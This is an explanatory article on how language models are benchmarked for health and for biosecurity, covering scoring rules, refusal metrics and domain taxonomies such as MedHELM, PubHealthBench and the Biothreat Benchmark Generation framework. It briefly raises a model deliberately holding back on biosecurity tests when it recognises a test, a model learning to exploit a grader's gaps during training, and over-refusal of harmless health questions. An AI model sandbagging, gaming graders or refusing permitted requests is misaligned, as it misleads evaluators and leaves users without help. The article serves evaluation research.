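# Benchmarks that test language models by domain: health and biosecurity

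## What these benchmarks are and why health and biosecurity are tested separately

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the model's answers. The items can be exam questions, messages from patients or laboratory problems. Because the set stays the same, researchers can compare the results of many models and human specialists. Developers and independent testers group test items by subject area, or domain, and report scores for each. Health and biosecurity are two such domains. They draw on much of the same biology, but health benchmarks test how well a model answers patients and clinicians, while biosecurity benchmarks test whether a model could help someone cause harm with biology and whether it would decline to do so.

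OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, covers biological and chemical capabilities in its "Preparedness Assessment", OpenAI's term for its check on severe risks. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. The same assessment also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The biology part has one group of tests for a level of ability that OpenAI calls High and another for a level it calls Critical. Both levels are capability thresholds, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the conclusion that both models in the release meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

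Health tests have usually been reported outside the preparedness section. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, Health is section 6, between robustness and hallucinations, and Preparedness is section 10, more than fifty pages later. Two shorter OpenAI documents from October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), have Health in the same position. OpenAI's earlier *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December, had health as a subsection of baseline safety evaluations, next to deception. All four documents place health among tests of how the model behaves towards its users. OpenAI labels the September health scores "higher is better", whereas a higher score on a preparedness test brings the model closer to a threshold.

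### How an item becomes a score

An invented example of a benchmark question is, "An adult has had a runny nose for two days but otherwise feels well. What is the sensible first step?" The options are (A) rest and fluids, (B) antibiotics, (C) a hospital visit and (D) an X-ray, and the answer key lists A. A model earns one point for choosing A and none for any other choice. The benchmark score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, so a model that gets 780 out of 1,000 right scores 78%.

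Even scoring multiple-choice answers takes some care. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. In early trials, their software marked some correct answers wrong because the model had ignored the format instructions. Small models did this most, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. The researchers rewrote the scoring rule to accept the letter, the exact text of the option, or both.

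Most real health questions are open-ended, so a test-writer can score answers with rubric criteria, which are statements about an answer that add or subtract points if they are true. Suppose someone writes, "My ankle aches after yesterday's run. What should I do?" An answer might earn 5 points for advising rest and 3 for asking whether the person can put weight on the foot, and lose 4 for advising another run the same day. An answer that advises rest and asks nothing would then get 5 out of a possible 8 points. When there are thousands of answers, an automated grader, which is a language model that scores another model's answers, usually decides which statements are true. Several graders together form a jury. HealthBench, OpenAI's public set of health conversations, uses criteria like these.

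A percentage means little on its own, so testers look for an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same items. In the biosecurity organisation SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two new models, scores about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions. That is nearly three times the expert baseline of 21.6%, although it would be a mediocre mark in a school exam.

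### What grouping by domain adds

A single total score can hide what a reader most needs to know. In the invented figures below, two models take the same 100 items, 80 on health and 20 on hazardous biology.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Health (80 items) | 60 right (75%) | 48 right (60%) |
| Biosecurity (20 items) | 4 right (20%) | 16 right (80%) |
| All 100 items | 64% | 64% |
| Macro-average of the two domains | 47.5% | 70% |

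The totals are identical, but a hospital would choose model A and a biosecurity team would worry about model B. The macro-average, which is the mean of the domain scores with each domain counted equally, is even more misleading here because it rewards hazardous knowledge and so puts B far ahead. No choice of weights fixes this unless the person combining the scores first decides whether a higher score in each domain is better or worse.

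The usual reason for testing models by domain is to improve them, not to assess hazards. In *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models*, Anjum, Arshad and colleagues (2025) argue that models with good general abilities often falter on specialised work, and that tests built for one field show developers where to improve. Their taxonomy has eight disciplines, including healthcare but not biosecurity. The omission is unsurprising because their argument assumes that everyone wants a model's weaknesses fixed, whereas in biosecurity a weakness may be welcome.

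### Knowing, serving and declining

Tests within a domain can measure different things. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as recall a fact, calculate a dose or find the fault in a failed experiment. Other tests measure how well a model helps a particular person, which also depends on whether the answer is clear, complete and suited to that person's situation. A refusal evaluation tests which requests a model declines and which it answers.

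A model can do well on tests of knowledge but less well at helping users. Warner and colleagues split their collection into tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended tasks, which include questions from patients. They ranked models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins against other models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tasks, with a win rate of 0.66, but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones, with 0.47. Automated graders scored the open-ended tasks, so part of the drop may reflect the graders' biases. On some of those tasks, though, one of the two graders was Google's own Gemini 3 Flash, so the graders were not all from competitors.

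Measuring refusal takes at least two numbers, one for how often a model refuses dangerous requests and one for how often it answers harmless ones. SecureBio's BioTIER test mixes harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* finds that the model, an earlier one from OpenAI, refuses 66% of the high-risk prompts and answers 99% of the safe ones. The first figure is weak, since the best models refuse over 90%. The second is needed because a model could get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. Testers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal, and in health it leaves a worried patient without an answer.

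Refusals also affect capability scores. If a model declines 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly, its plain score is 45%. Its refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions it answered, is 75%. The refusal-corrected score is more useful for judging what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra is a score of this type. SecureBio warns that such scores do not describe the help that ordinary users get with the safeguards on.

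None of these tests directly measures uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. A model may answer laboratory questions very well and still be little help to someone who lacks the skill to act on the answers. Researchers need human participants and a comparison group to measure uplift.

### Dual-use knowledge

Dual-use knowledge has beneficial uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. Much of biology is dual-use. For example, understanding how an infection spreads helps a public health team stop an outbreak, but some of that understanding could also help someone start one.

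When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026, it presented Astra as the best model in the world for scientists, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). It based this partly on a new high score on the Vals Science Index, where models interpret real biological data and run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. But the system card released the same day classed biological ability as a risk.

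*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's descriptions of several of these tests, some of which measure abilities that would be useful in a research tool. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet made public. OpenAI says the test explores whether a model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to pursue. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI justifies this test on safety grounds, saying that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee.

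The overlap is clearest in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences. Its table of contents includes medicinal chemistry and genomics under "Beneficial Capability Evaluations", and tests on laboratory protocols and troubleshooting under the biological "Preparedness Evaluations". Biologists need both sets of skills. A test's heading seems to depend as much on what OpenAI wants to find out as on the biology being tested.

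A higher score can be good news in health and bad news in biosecurity, and this affects how testers work. Health benchmarks are most useful when they test the model that patients and doctors will use. Biosecurity evaluators want to measure the most a model can do, and the versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested included an unreleased one without biological safeguards. Low biosecurity scores are also harder to interpret. They could mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that it held back because it recognised a test, whereas a low health score usually just means that the model did badly. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that GPT-6.2 held back, since its results slipped slightly on the tests for the High level. Those scores contain no direct evidence of this, and SecureBio's results were mixed, up about three points on virology and down on two other sets.

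Health and biosecurity tests also differ in how much is public. Anyone can inspect HealthBench. But when OpenAI had two experts in pandemic science try to get dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, it published only their overall verdict, that the model was weak at producing them. In the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI explains that the specific findings could themselves pose a risk.

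### From licensing exams to hazard tests

The first widely used medical benchmarks for language models were exams. MedQA, which Di Jin and colleagues published in 2021, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. In 2023, Karan Singhal and colleagues at Google assembled MultiMedQA, which combined MedQA with five other existing question sets and a new set of health questions that people type into search engines. A higher score on these benchmarks was better.

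The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, published in 2024 by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, tests for hazardous knowledge, so a lower score can be the goal. It uses multiple-choice questions, as a medical exam does, but its more than 3,600 questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Li and colleagues also used it to test "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a trained model. An unlearning method succeeds if it lowers the WMDP score towards the level of guessing while preserving the model's general ability.

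The older medical sets have since become saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that the benchmarks no longer separate them. Warner and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that MultiMedQA was mostly saturated because it mainly tests factual recall that the best models have mastered. MedQA could still separate weak models from strong ones, however, since the average score across all the models they ran, some of them very small, was 78%.

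Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026 Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, became the first to score 100% on MedQA. OpenEvidence had earlier announced a perfect score on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which is a different test. Later models can match Darwin's MedQA score but not beat it, and a model that matches it may be better or worse at skills that MedQA doesn't test. Most doctors will not use Darwin. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* describes it as a research preview open only to institutional partners and researchers, while the company offers three other new models free to American clinicians.

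Test-makers have responded with harder questions. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level clinical problems, the models that Warner and colleagues ran averaged only about 24%. Biosecurity testers have also turned to other benchmarks. The knowledge benchmarks in SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra do not include WMDP. They draw on biology research and laboratory work, and the model scored far above the median expert across these as well.

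## Dividing the subject into domains

Health and biosecurity are each too broad for a single score to be very useful, so test-makers divide them into smaller domains. This division, called a taxonomy, affects how the results look and which tests exist. Test-makers usually collect items to fill the domains they have defined, so they may never test a skill that falls outside them.

Most taxonomies in these fields group items by the task the user wants done, by topic, by level of risk, or by the steps a person planning harm would need to take. Suppose a school nurse asks a model to draft a letter to parents about a case of chickenpox. A task-based scheme would classify this request as patient communication, a topic-based scheme as infectious disease, and a risk-based scheme as harmless. It would not fit any category in a scheme based on steps towards harm.

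The best division depends on the decision someone has to make. A hospital considering a model for writing discharge notes wants scores by task. A public health agency has teams for particular diseases and hazards, so it can act on scores by topic. If a model does badly on food safety, for example, the food safety team knows to check its advice. Dividing by level of risk is most useful for testing safeguards. *BioTIER* (2026), for instance, separates 398 prompts that models should refuse from 144 that they should answer. Scores for each step towards harm help a developer find where in a plan a model would be most useful.

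Test-makers can also combine divisions. HealthBench sorts its conversations by theme and its rubric criteria by axis, meaning the quality each criterion judges. Reviewers sometimes sort whole benchmarks instead of items. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a systematic review, sorts 39 benchmarks into tests of knowledge, tests of practice, and hybrids that cover both.

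### Health by task: MedHELM

MedHELM is a set of medical benchmarks grouped by the tasks that doctors, nurses, researchers and office staff do. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) built it because earlier tests had concentrated on a small part of that work. Their paper, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, cites a review in which 64% of evaluations of language models in healthcare gave priority to licensing exams and diagnosis, and only 5% used real patient records. Time-consuming jobs such as choosing billing codes got little attention.

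The taxonomy has 5 categories, split into 22 subcategories and then 121 tasks. For example, the category of clinical decision support includes the subcategory "supporting diagnostic decisions", and one task within that is interpreting laboratory results.

Bedi and colleagues worked with a clinician to arrange the tasks in the review into a draft of 98 tasks in 21 subcategories. They then surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties. The clinicians saw the names of the subcategories and assigned each to one of the five categories, and 96.7% of their choices matched what the researchers had intended. They also rated how fully the draft covered routine medical work, with an average score of 4.21 out of 5, and wrote 107 comments. The researchers used the comments to expand the draft to its final size.

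The 96.7% agreement therefore applies to the draft, and the exercise was fairly easy. Few clinicians would struggle to place "documenting patient visits" when one of the five categories is clinical documentation. High agreement suggests that the labels are clear, but a different set of five categories might have done just as well. According to the preprint by Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), 26 of the 29 clinicians were from Stanford University, as were most of the researchers. Staff at a rural clinic might have listed different tasks.

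The preprint had 35 benchmarks and the published version has 37. In both, every subcategory has at least one benchmark, but 15 of the 22 have only one. The table gives the published figures, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the nine models the researchers tested.

| Category | Subcategories | Benchmarks | Lowest and highest model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 4 | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
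| Clinical note generation | 4 | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Patient communication and education | 5 | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Medical research assistance | 5 | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 4 | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

These scores are out of date. The nine models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were released in 2025 or earlier. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5, which was not among them, led the MedHELM leaderboard, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026).

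All nine models did worst in administration, perhaps because they had not seen this kind of data in training, as Bedi and colleagues suggest. The score also depends heavily on which five benchmarks represent the category. DeepSeek R1, one of the two strongest models, averaged 0.61 across them, with scores ranging from 0.30 on choosing billing codes to 0.90 on questions about referrals to a particular clinic. Without the billing benchmark, its average would have been 0.69, almost the same as its 0.70 for both decision support and research. Without the clinic benchmark, it would have been 0.54.

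If a domain has only one benchmark, the domain score is just that benchmark's score. DeepSeek R1 would have looked nearly useless at administration if billing codes had been the only test, and excellent if the clinic referrals had been. Any oddity in the benchmark, such as a strict scoring rule or one hospital's way of writing notes, also affects the domain score. Adding more questions of the same kind makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the oddity. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw firm conclusions about the thinly covered subcategories.

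A subcategory's only benchmark can also become saturated, leaving no way to distinguish good models from better ones in that subcategory. MedQA is saturated, but its category, decision support, has eleven other benchmarks that can still distinguish them. The benchmark on turning clinical questions into database queries is not saturated, according to Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM EHRSQL* page.

### Public health by topic: PubHealthBench

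In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency built a benchmark, divided into ten topic areas, to test how well models know the British government's public health guidance. They used a language model to write multiple-choice questions from 687 guidance documents, then removed questions that seemed faulty, leaving 8,090.

Five of the areas concern infections:

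- blood safety, hepatitis, HIV and sexually transmitted infections
- stomach illness and food safety
- infections caught in healthcare, drug resistance and sepsis
- tuberculosis, travel and emerging infections, including those that spread from animals
- immunisation and the diseases that vaccines prevent

The rest are chemicals and toxicology, radiation, climate and health, health protection for socially excluded groups, and "Other".

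This arrangement is practical for an agency that issues guidance. Each question has a source document, so when the guidance changes, staff can find the questions that need replacing. They can also see which subjects a model scores lowest on. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring of the 21 models given the full test, scored 92.5% overall, with a low of 89.9% on radiation and a high of 97.4% on climate and health. Across all the models, scores tended to be lower on chemicals and toxicology.

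Gaps of a few points between topics call for some caution. Harris and colleagues estimate from a manual check of 800 questions that about 5.5% of the benchmark is ambiguous or invalid. If the bad questions cluster in certain areas, they could account for part of the difference. Also, nobody can act on a low score in the "Other" area without looking at the questions.

Harris and colleagues also sorted the same questions by intended audience. GPT-4.5 scored 96.1% on guidance for the general public and 91.5% on guidance for clinicians, and most of the other models also scored higher on public guidance. The topic scores could not have shown this difference, because most health topics have guidance for both groups. This is somewhat reassuring, because the researchers think members of the public are probably the users most at risk from a chatbot's mistakes.

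The topic areas also show that health and biosecurity are hard to separate. Harris and colleagues describe public health as running "from biosecurity to tackling health inequalities". Infectious-disease control and chemical exposures lie between the two fields because some knowledge of each topic is dual-use. Removing knowledge about infections from a model to make it safer might also worsen the advice it gives the public.

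Testers therefore can't tell from a topic label alone whether a high score is desirable. They also have to look at what the questions require the model to do. PubHealthBench avoids this problem because it draws only on published guidance about protecting people. A biosecurity benchmark with an "infectious disease" domain would still have the problem, which is one reason its designers might prefer to divide the subject by threat.

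### Biosecurity by threat: the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework breaks down what an attacker would have to do into questions for a model. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a response to three weaknesses in existing benchmarks. Long lists of unconnected questions do not show whether a model could help with a complete task. Benchmarks such as WMDP seem designed around the threat from sophisticated attackers, although people with little skill stand to gain more from a model's help. Existing tests also largely leave out the practical side of an attack, which is not strictly biology.

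They illustrate the first weakness with two imaginary models that answer 100 biosecurity questions. The first gets 40 right and the second 50, so the second looks more dangerous. But the questions fall into ten groups of ten, each measuring a different aspect of risk, such as accuracy or potential damage. The first model gets four right in every group. The second gets all ten right in five groups and none right in the other five, including those on potential damage, so it is no longer clear which model is the greater risk.

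The framework has five levels, and a harmless parallel makes them easier to follow. Imagine a benchmark on running a flu vaccination day.

1. A category is a broad area of activity, such as preparing the supplies.
2. An element is a part of it, such as storing the vaccine.
3. A task is a specific job, such as choosing a fridge.
4. A query is something a person would need to find out to do that job, such as how cold the fridge should be.
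5. A prompt is the exact wording that goes to the model, such as "Explain to a new nurse how to check that a vaccine fridge is cold enough."

The real framework so far covers only bacterial threats. Ten biosecurity experts helped settle its 9 categories and 27 elements, then listed 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote the queries, with the non-experts imitating the questions of a less skilled attacker. Each task went to at least three writers, including at least one expert, and the writers produced 2,991 queries in total. The researchers then removed queries that anyone could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates and set aside those that applied to terrorism in general, which left 1,361. They published the categories and elements but restricted the full task list to vetted users because it could serve as a plan for an attack.

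*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) covers the next step, turning queries into prompts, which produced a benchmark of 1,010 prompts. Each prompt belongs to a task, an element and a category, so an evaluator can add up results at any of these levels. If a new technology changes one part of the threat, the researchers can revise the corresponding part of the benchmark and keep the rest.

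Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried the benchmark on one unnamed open-source model. They took steps to reduce refusals because they wanted plenty of answers to rate. The model declined about 8.1% of the prompts, which is therefore not the refusal rate an ordinary user would see. Fifteen experts then rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, hazard to the public and how readily a user would accept them.

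On the main ten-point scales, the researchers used 6 as a cautious threshold of concern and 8 as a more tolerant one. At the cautious threshold, 87.7% of answers counted as accurate, 42.3% as complete and 17.8% as hazardous. Only 10.0% reached it on all three scales, and 1.0% reached the tolerant threshold on all three. The combined figures matter most, because an accurate answer may be harmless or too vague to act on. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk, though they were concerned by how rarely it refused.

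They also gave the model overall grades of B+ at the cautious threshold and A- at the tolerant one. These deserve less weight than the percentages, because the individual grades behind them match the paper's conversion table only if the columns for the two thresholds are swapped. As labelled, the table would change the model's C for completeness at the cautious threshold to an F.

The division by threat was meant to show where the risk lay, but it revealed little in this pilot. The share of answers that reached the cautious threshold on all three scales ranged from 0% to 16% across the nine categories. Ackerman and colleagues did not consider the differences drastic and advised improving safeguards generally rather than for particular categories. Because the pilot tested only one model, it is hard to know whether that model's risk was spread across the categories or the categories were too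 coarse to show the differences.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, similarly recommends tasks that match individual steps in a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can combine the results to estimate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. Such estimates require care because real plans can loop back or take other routes, so failure at one step need not end the plan. Ackerman and colleagues avoided the common term "biothreat chain" for this reason.

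*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) bases its eight risk categories on policy instead of an attacker's plan, drawing on the Biological Weapons Convention, the World Health Organization, American executive orders and the EU AI Act. The test therefore reflects concerns that governments have already agreed on, although laws may lag behind the technology. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticises the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework for focusing on tasks and having no explicit scale for how far a request has escalated. A request for background and a request for the last missing detail may be part of the same task, but the second is more worrying.

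### Keeping method and domain apart

All these schemes classify tests by subject. Confusing a test's subject with how testers run it makes the results easy to misread. In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed a taxonomy for AI and biology that separates the two.

The Forum's three methods are benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies of uplift. In a red-team exercise, people probe the model interactively, often by simulating misuse. The four domains are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge and the automation of biological work. The Forum further divides hazardous knowledge into six steps, from having an idea to amplifying an attack's effects. Tests of safeguards can span the domains, because testers can examine the same kind of knowledge before and after a developer adds protections.

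A developer could use this scheme to find gaps in its testing, such as having several benchmarks for hazardous knowledge but no controlled study. A claim such as "low risk on hazardous knowledge" means little unless the reader knows which method produced it and whether the safeguards were on.

MedHELM's results show that the same distinction matters in health. Models scored highest on note generation and patient communication. A jury of automated graders rated the answers in all six note-generation benchmarks and five of the eight patient-communication benchmarks. No benchmark in administration or research used a jury, and most counted exact matches with a correct answer, which may be a harsher way to score. Bedi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' strength in free writing, but part of it could come from the scoring. It is safer to compare two models within a category than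 to conclude that a model is better at writing notes than at administration.

### Checks for any taxonomy

Readers can learn a lot about a set of domain scores by checking the taxonomy for coverage, overlap, evenness and agreement among experts.

Readers can check a benchmark's coverage by comparing its list of domains with its tests. MedHELM covers every subcategory, but its 37 benchmarks provide limited evidence about its 121 tasks. Three of the five administration benchmarks concern referrals, and none of the five descriptions mentions scheduling staff or managing stock, although the taxonomy includes both. After experts wrote the first prompts for BioTIER, its developers looked for missing themes and had more prompts written to fill the gaps. Sometimes outsiders cannot check coverage. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points to a private test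 of 33 questions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's report describes the subject as biological weapons but does not list the subtasks, so readers cannot tell whether the questions require simple recall or something harder.

Overlap is a problem when an item could reasonably go in two domains. MedHELM puts MedAlign, a benchmark that includes summaries of patient records, under decision support instead of note generation because the summaries help clinicians make decisions. This follows its stated rule of classifying by purpose. Other placements are harder to predict. For example, a benchmark on spotting racial bias in medical answers comes under research assistance. Questions can also overlap in ways that are hard to see. Ackerman and colleagues warn that 10 or 20 prompts may all depend on one underlying ability, so that a single improvement in a model looks like progress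 in many areas.

A division is even if its domains have similar amounts of evidence. In the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, the largest category has 279 queries and the smallest has 30. The pilot's percentages for the smallest category are consistent with a total of only 18 answers. If that is the total, one expert judgement could change a result by more than five percentage points. Uneven domains also affect overall averages. Decision support has 12 of MedHELM's 37 benchmarks and administration has 5, so an average over benchmarks gives decision support more than twice the weight of administration.

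Agreement among experts is the strongest evidence when the experts are independent and the task is hard enough for them to disagree. The ten specialists who reviewed the biothreat categories had also helped to shape them, so their approval is weaker evidence than approval from uninvolved specialists would be. MedHELM's clinicians were separate from the design team, but they sorted subcategory names rather than test items. A tougher check would be to give unlabelled items to specialists from several institutions and see whether they assign each item to the same domain.

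## Scoring health questions that have a fixed answer

A health question is easiest to score when it has one correct answer that a program can check, such as a letter, a number or a list of billing codes. Nineteen of the 30 benchmarks in Medmarks, an open suite by Warner and colleagues, consist of such questions. Even so, the score depends on how the tester words the prompt, reads the reply and counts refusals.

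### Multiple-choice questions

Scoring starts with the prompt. For PubHealthBench, Harris and colleagues gave each model a question and seven options, labelled A to G. They told it to reply only "The answer is (X)", with its chosen letter in place of X. The prompt also specified guidance as of 8 January 2025, because official advice changes.

A program then has to find the chosen option in the reply. The crudest programs accept only a bare letter, so they reject many correct replies. In the early trials of Medmarks, small models and models with extra medical training were especially likely to ignore format instructions, so a strict rule could have made medical training look harmful.

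Medmarks' grading function accepts more answer formats. It removes leftover reasoning text and ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. The answer can be a letter alone, a letter followed by the option's text, or a letter near a phrase such as "the answer is". If the function finds none of these, it searches the end of the reply for a letter, skipping any that are negated, as in "not C". Finally, it looks for the option's exact wording in the first or last sentence.

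The table shows how these steps should treat invented replies to the earlier runny-nose question, where the correct answer is A (rest and fluids).

| Reply | Bare-letter rule | Medmarks' function |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right |
| a) Rest and fluids. | Wrong | Right |
| Not B. The answer is A. | Wrong | Right |
| I would suggest rest and fluids. | Wrong | Right |
| A long paragraph that mentions rest and fluids only in the middle | Wrong | Wrong |
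| B) Rest and fluids | Wrong | Wrong |

Warner and colleagues list the last two as known pitfalls. The final reply contradicts itself, so no rule can determine for certain what the model meant. They expect to find more pitfalls if developers use the function to reward models during training, since a model can learn to write replies that exploit the function's gaps.

The last step is to count the correct answers, which requires the tester to decide how to treat refusals. Harris and colleagues count them as wrong. Scored this way on a reviewed subset of 760 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 80.7% and came 18th of 24 models. Its refusal-corrected score was 91.8%, which would have put it joint fourth. The corrected score is a better measure of what the model knew, though the lower one is closer to what a user would have experienced. The choice of rule didn't affect most of the other models' scores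 because they refused no questions.

Faulty questions also make scores harder to interpret. A physician reviewed samples from four of the Medmarks benchmarks and found questions with missing units, missing options, or references to a photograph or heart tracing that the dataset didn't include. In PubHealthBench, faulty questions usually have a second option as good as the official answer. Models still got about 60% of the faulty questions right, and Harris and colleagues estimate that the highest realistic score is about 97%. GPT-4.5's score of 92.5% is about 4.5 points below that.

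### Calculations and extracted information

For a calculation, the program compares numbers instead of letters. MedCalc-Bench, one of the Medmarks benchmarks, has 1,100 questions based on 55 calculators that clinicians use. A decimal answer from a formula is marked correct if it is within 5% of the right value. Dates, durations and points-based clinical scores have to match exactly.

Suppose a question asks for the body mass index of someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall. The correct answer is about 22.9, and any answer from about 21.7 to 24.0 is marked correct. This range allows for rounding, but a model that misread the height as 1.78 m would answer 22.1 and also be marked correct.

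Warner and colleagues also gave some models a calculator and a tool for running code. Several improved a lot, but others got worse, sometimes because of how they formatted their answers. In 47% of the cases where the Chinese model GLM 4.7 did worse with tools, the scoring program could not read its final answer. Thirteen times, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got the correct result from a tool and then submitted a different answer.

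Extraction items ask for information from a document, often several pieces at once, so a reply can be partly right. To score billing codes, Bedi and colleagues use a measure called F1 in MedHELM. It combines precision, the share of the model's codes that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct codes that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If four codes apply to a note and the model lists five, three of them correct, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. A model can't get a high F1 score by listing every possible code, because its precision would be very low.

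When a model writes a database query, Bedi and colleagues run it and compare the output with the expected result, since two differently worded queries can both be correct. Prompt wording can affect a model's score, so the eCream Project's *ECREAM-LLM Leaderboard*, which covers medical tasks in six languages, tests every task with several prompts to reduce this effect.

### What Medmarks found

In the full Medmarks results, from May 2026, Warner and colleagues tested 61 models in 71 configurations, because they ran some at several levels of reasoning effort or in compressed versions. They ran all of them on the 19 verifiable benchmarks, whose answers a program can check, but only 12 also on the open-ended ones.

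Average scores on the verifiable benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark | Content | Items | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealthBench | British public health guidance | 7,929 | 0.83 |
| LongHealth | Finding and sorting facts in long patient records | 400 | 0.80–0.83 |
| MedQA | American licensing exams | 1,270 | 0.78 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 4,180 | 0.66 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Clinical calculations | 1,100 | 0.44 |
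| M-ARC | Unusual cases that catch out inflexible reasoning | 100 | 0.37 |
| MedXpertQA | Expert-level questions in 17 specialties | 2,460 | 0.24 |

These averages depend on both the test's difficulty and which models took it. MedXpertQA questions have about ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Large models that researchers can run themselves averaged about 29%, and the smallest averaged about 15%. Warner and colleagues described the benchmark as largely unsolved, but newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have since scored 74% to 84% on a version with images, according to the AI data company Mercor.

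Medical training usually helped. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3 27B, had a win rate of 0.50, compared with 0.46 for the original. More reasoning effort also helped OpenAI's open models on nearly every benchmark.

The ranking changed considerably between the verifiable and open-ended benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from first on the verifiable benchmarks (a win rate of 0.663) to eighth on the open-ended ones (0.471), and GPT-5.2 rose from fifth to first. Baichuan M2, a much smaller medical model that ranked 21st on the verifiable benchmarks, narrowly beat Gemini on the open-ended ones. Gemini's fall in rank is more informative than its fall in win rate, because the open-ended comparison included few weak models for it to beat.

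Small gaps in the ranking mean little. In an earlier version, Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, GPT-5.1 led Grok 4 by 0.0004, and GPT-5.2 was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. By May, the suite had grown from 14 verifiable benchmarks to 19, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had been added to the list, and Claude had overtaken GPT-5.2. The May ranking predates GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so it doesn't show which model is best now.

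### The order of the options

A model that knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears among the options. To test this, Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. They measured the gap between each model's best and worst scores. Smaller models tended to have larger gaps, but order affected some leading models too.

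The clearest case was Grok 4 on M-ARC, where its scores differed by 11 points. Models can give different replies to the same prompt, so some of that gap could have been due to chance. When the researchers repeated the test without shuffling, Grok 4's gap shrank to 2 points, which suggests order was the main cause. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.1, whose gap shrank from 5 points to 3, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose gap shrank from 5 to 2. M-ARC has only 100 questions, so each point is a single question.

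Adding a wrong option can also lower scores. Medbullets, a set of questions in the style of licensing exams, comes in versions with four and five options. Some models, especially small ones, scored much lower with five. Part of the drop is expected, because random guessing would score 25% with four options and 20% with five. But a model that strongly favored one answer to each question should have scored about the same on both versions.

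Testers can reduce order effects by averaging several runs with the answer options shuffled, although each extra run adds to the cost. With a single run, a lead of a few points may come from the order of the options.

### The same questions without options

The two Medmarks subsets differ in subject as well as format, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format. PubHealthBench allows a cleaner comparison because Harris and colleagues gave the models the same 760 reviewed questions with and without answer options. When there were no options, GPT-4o mini graded each reply by comparing it with the correct answer and relevant passages from the guidance. To pass, a reply had to include every key detail, and any extra detail had to appear in those passages.

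| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
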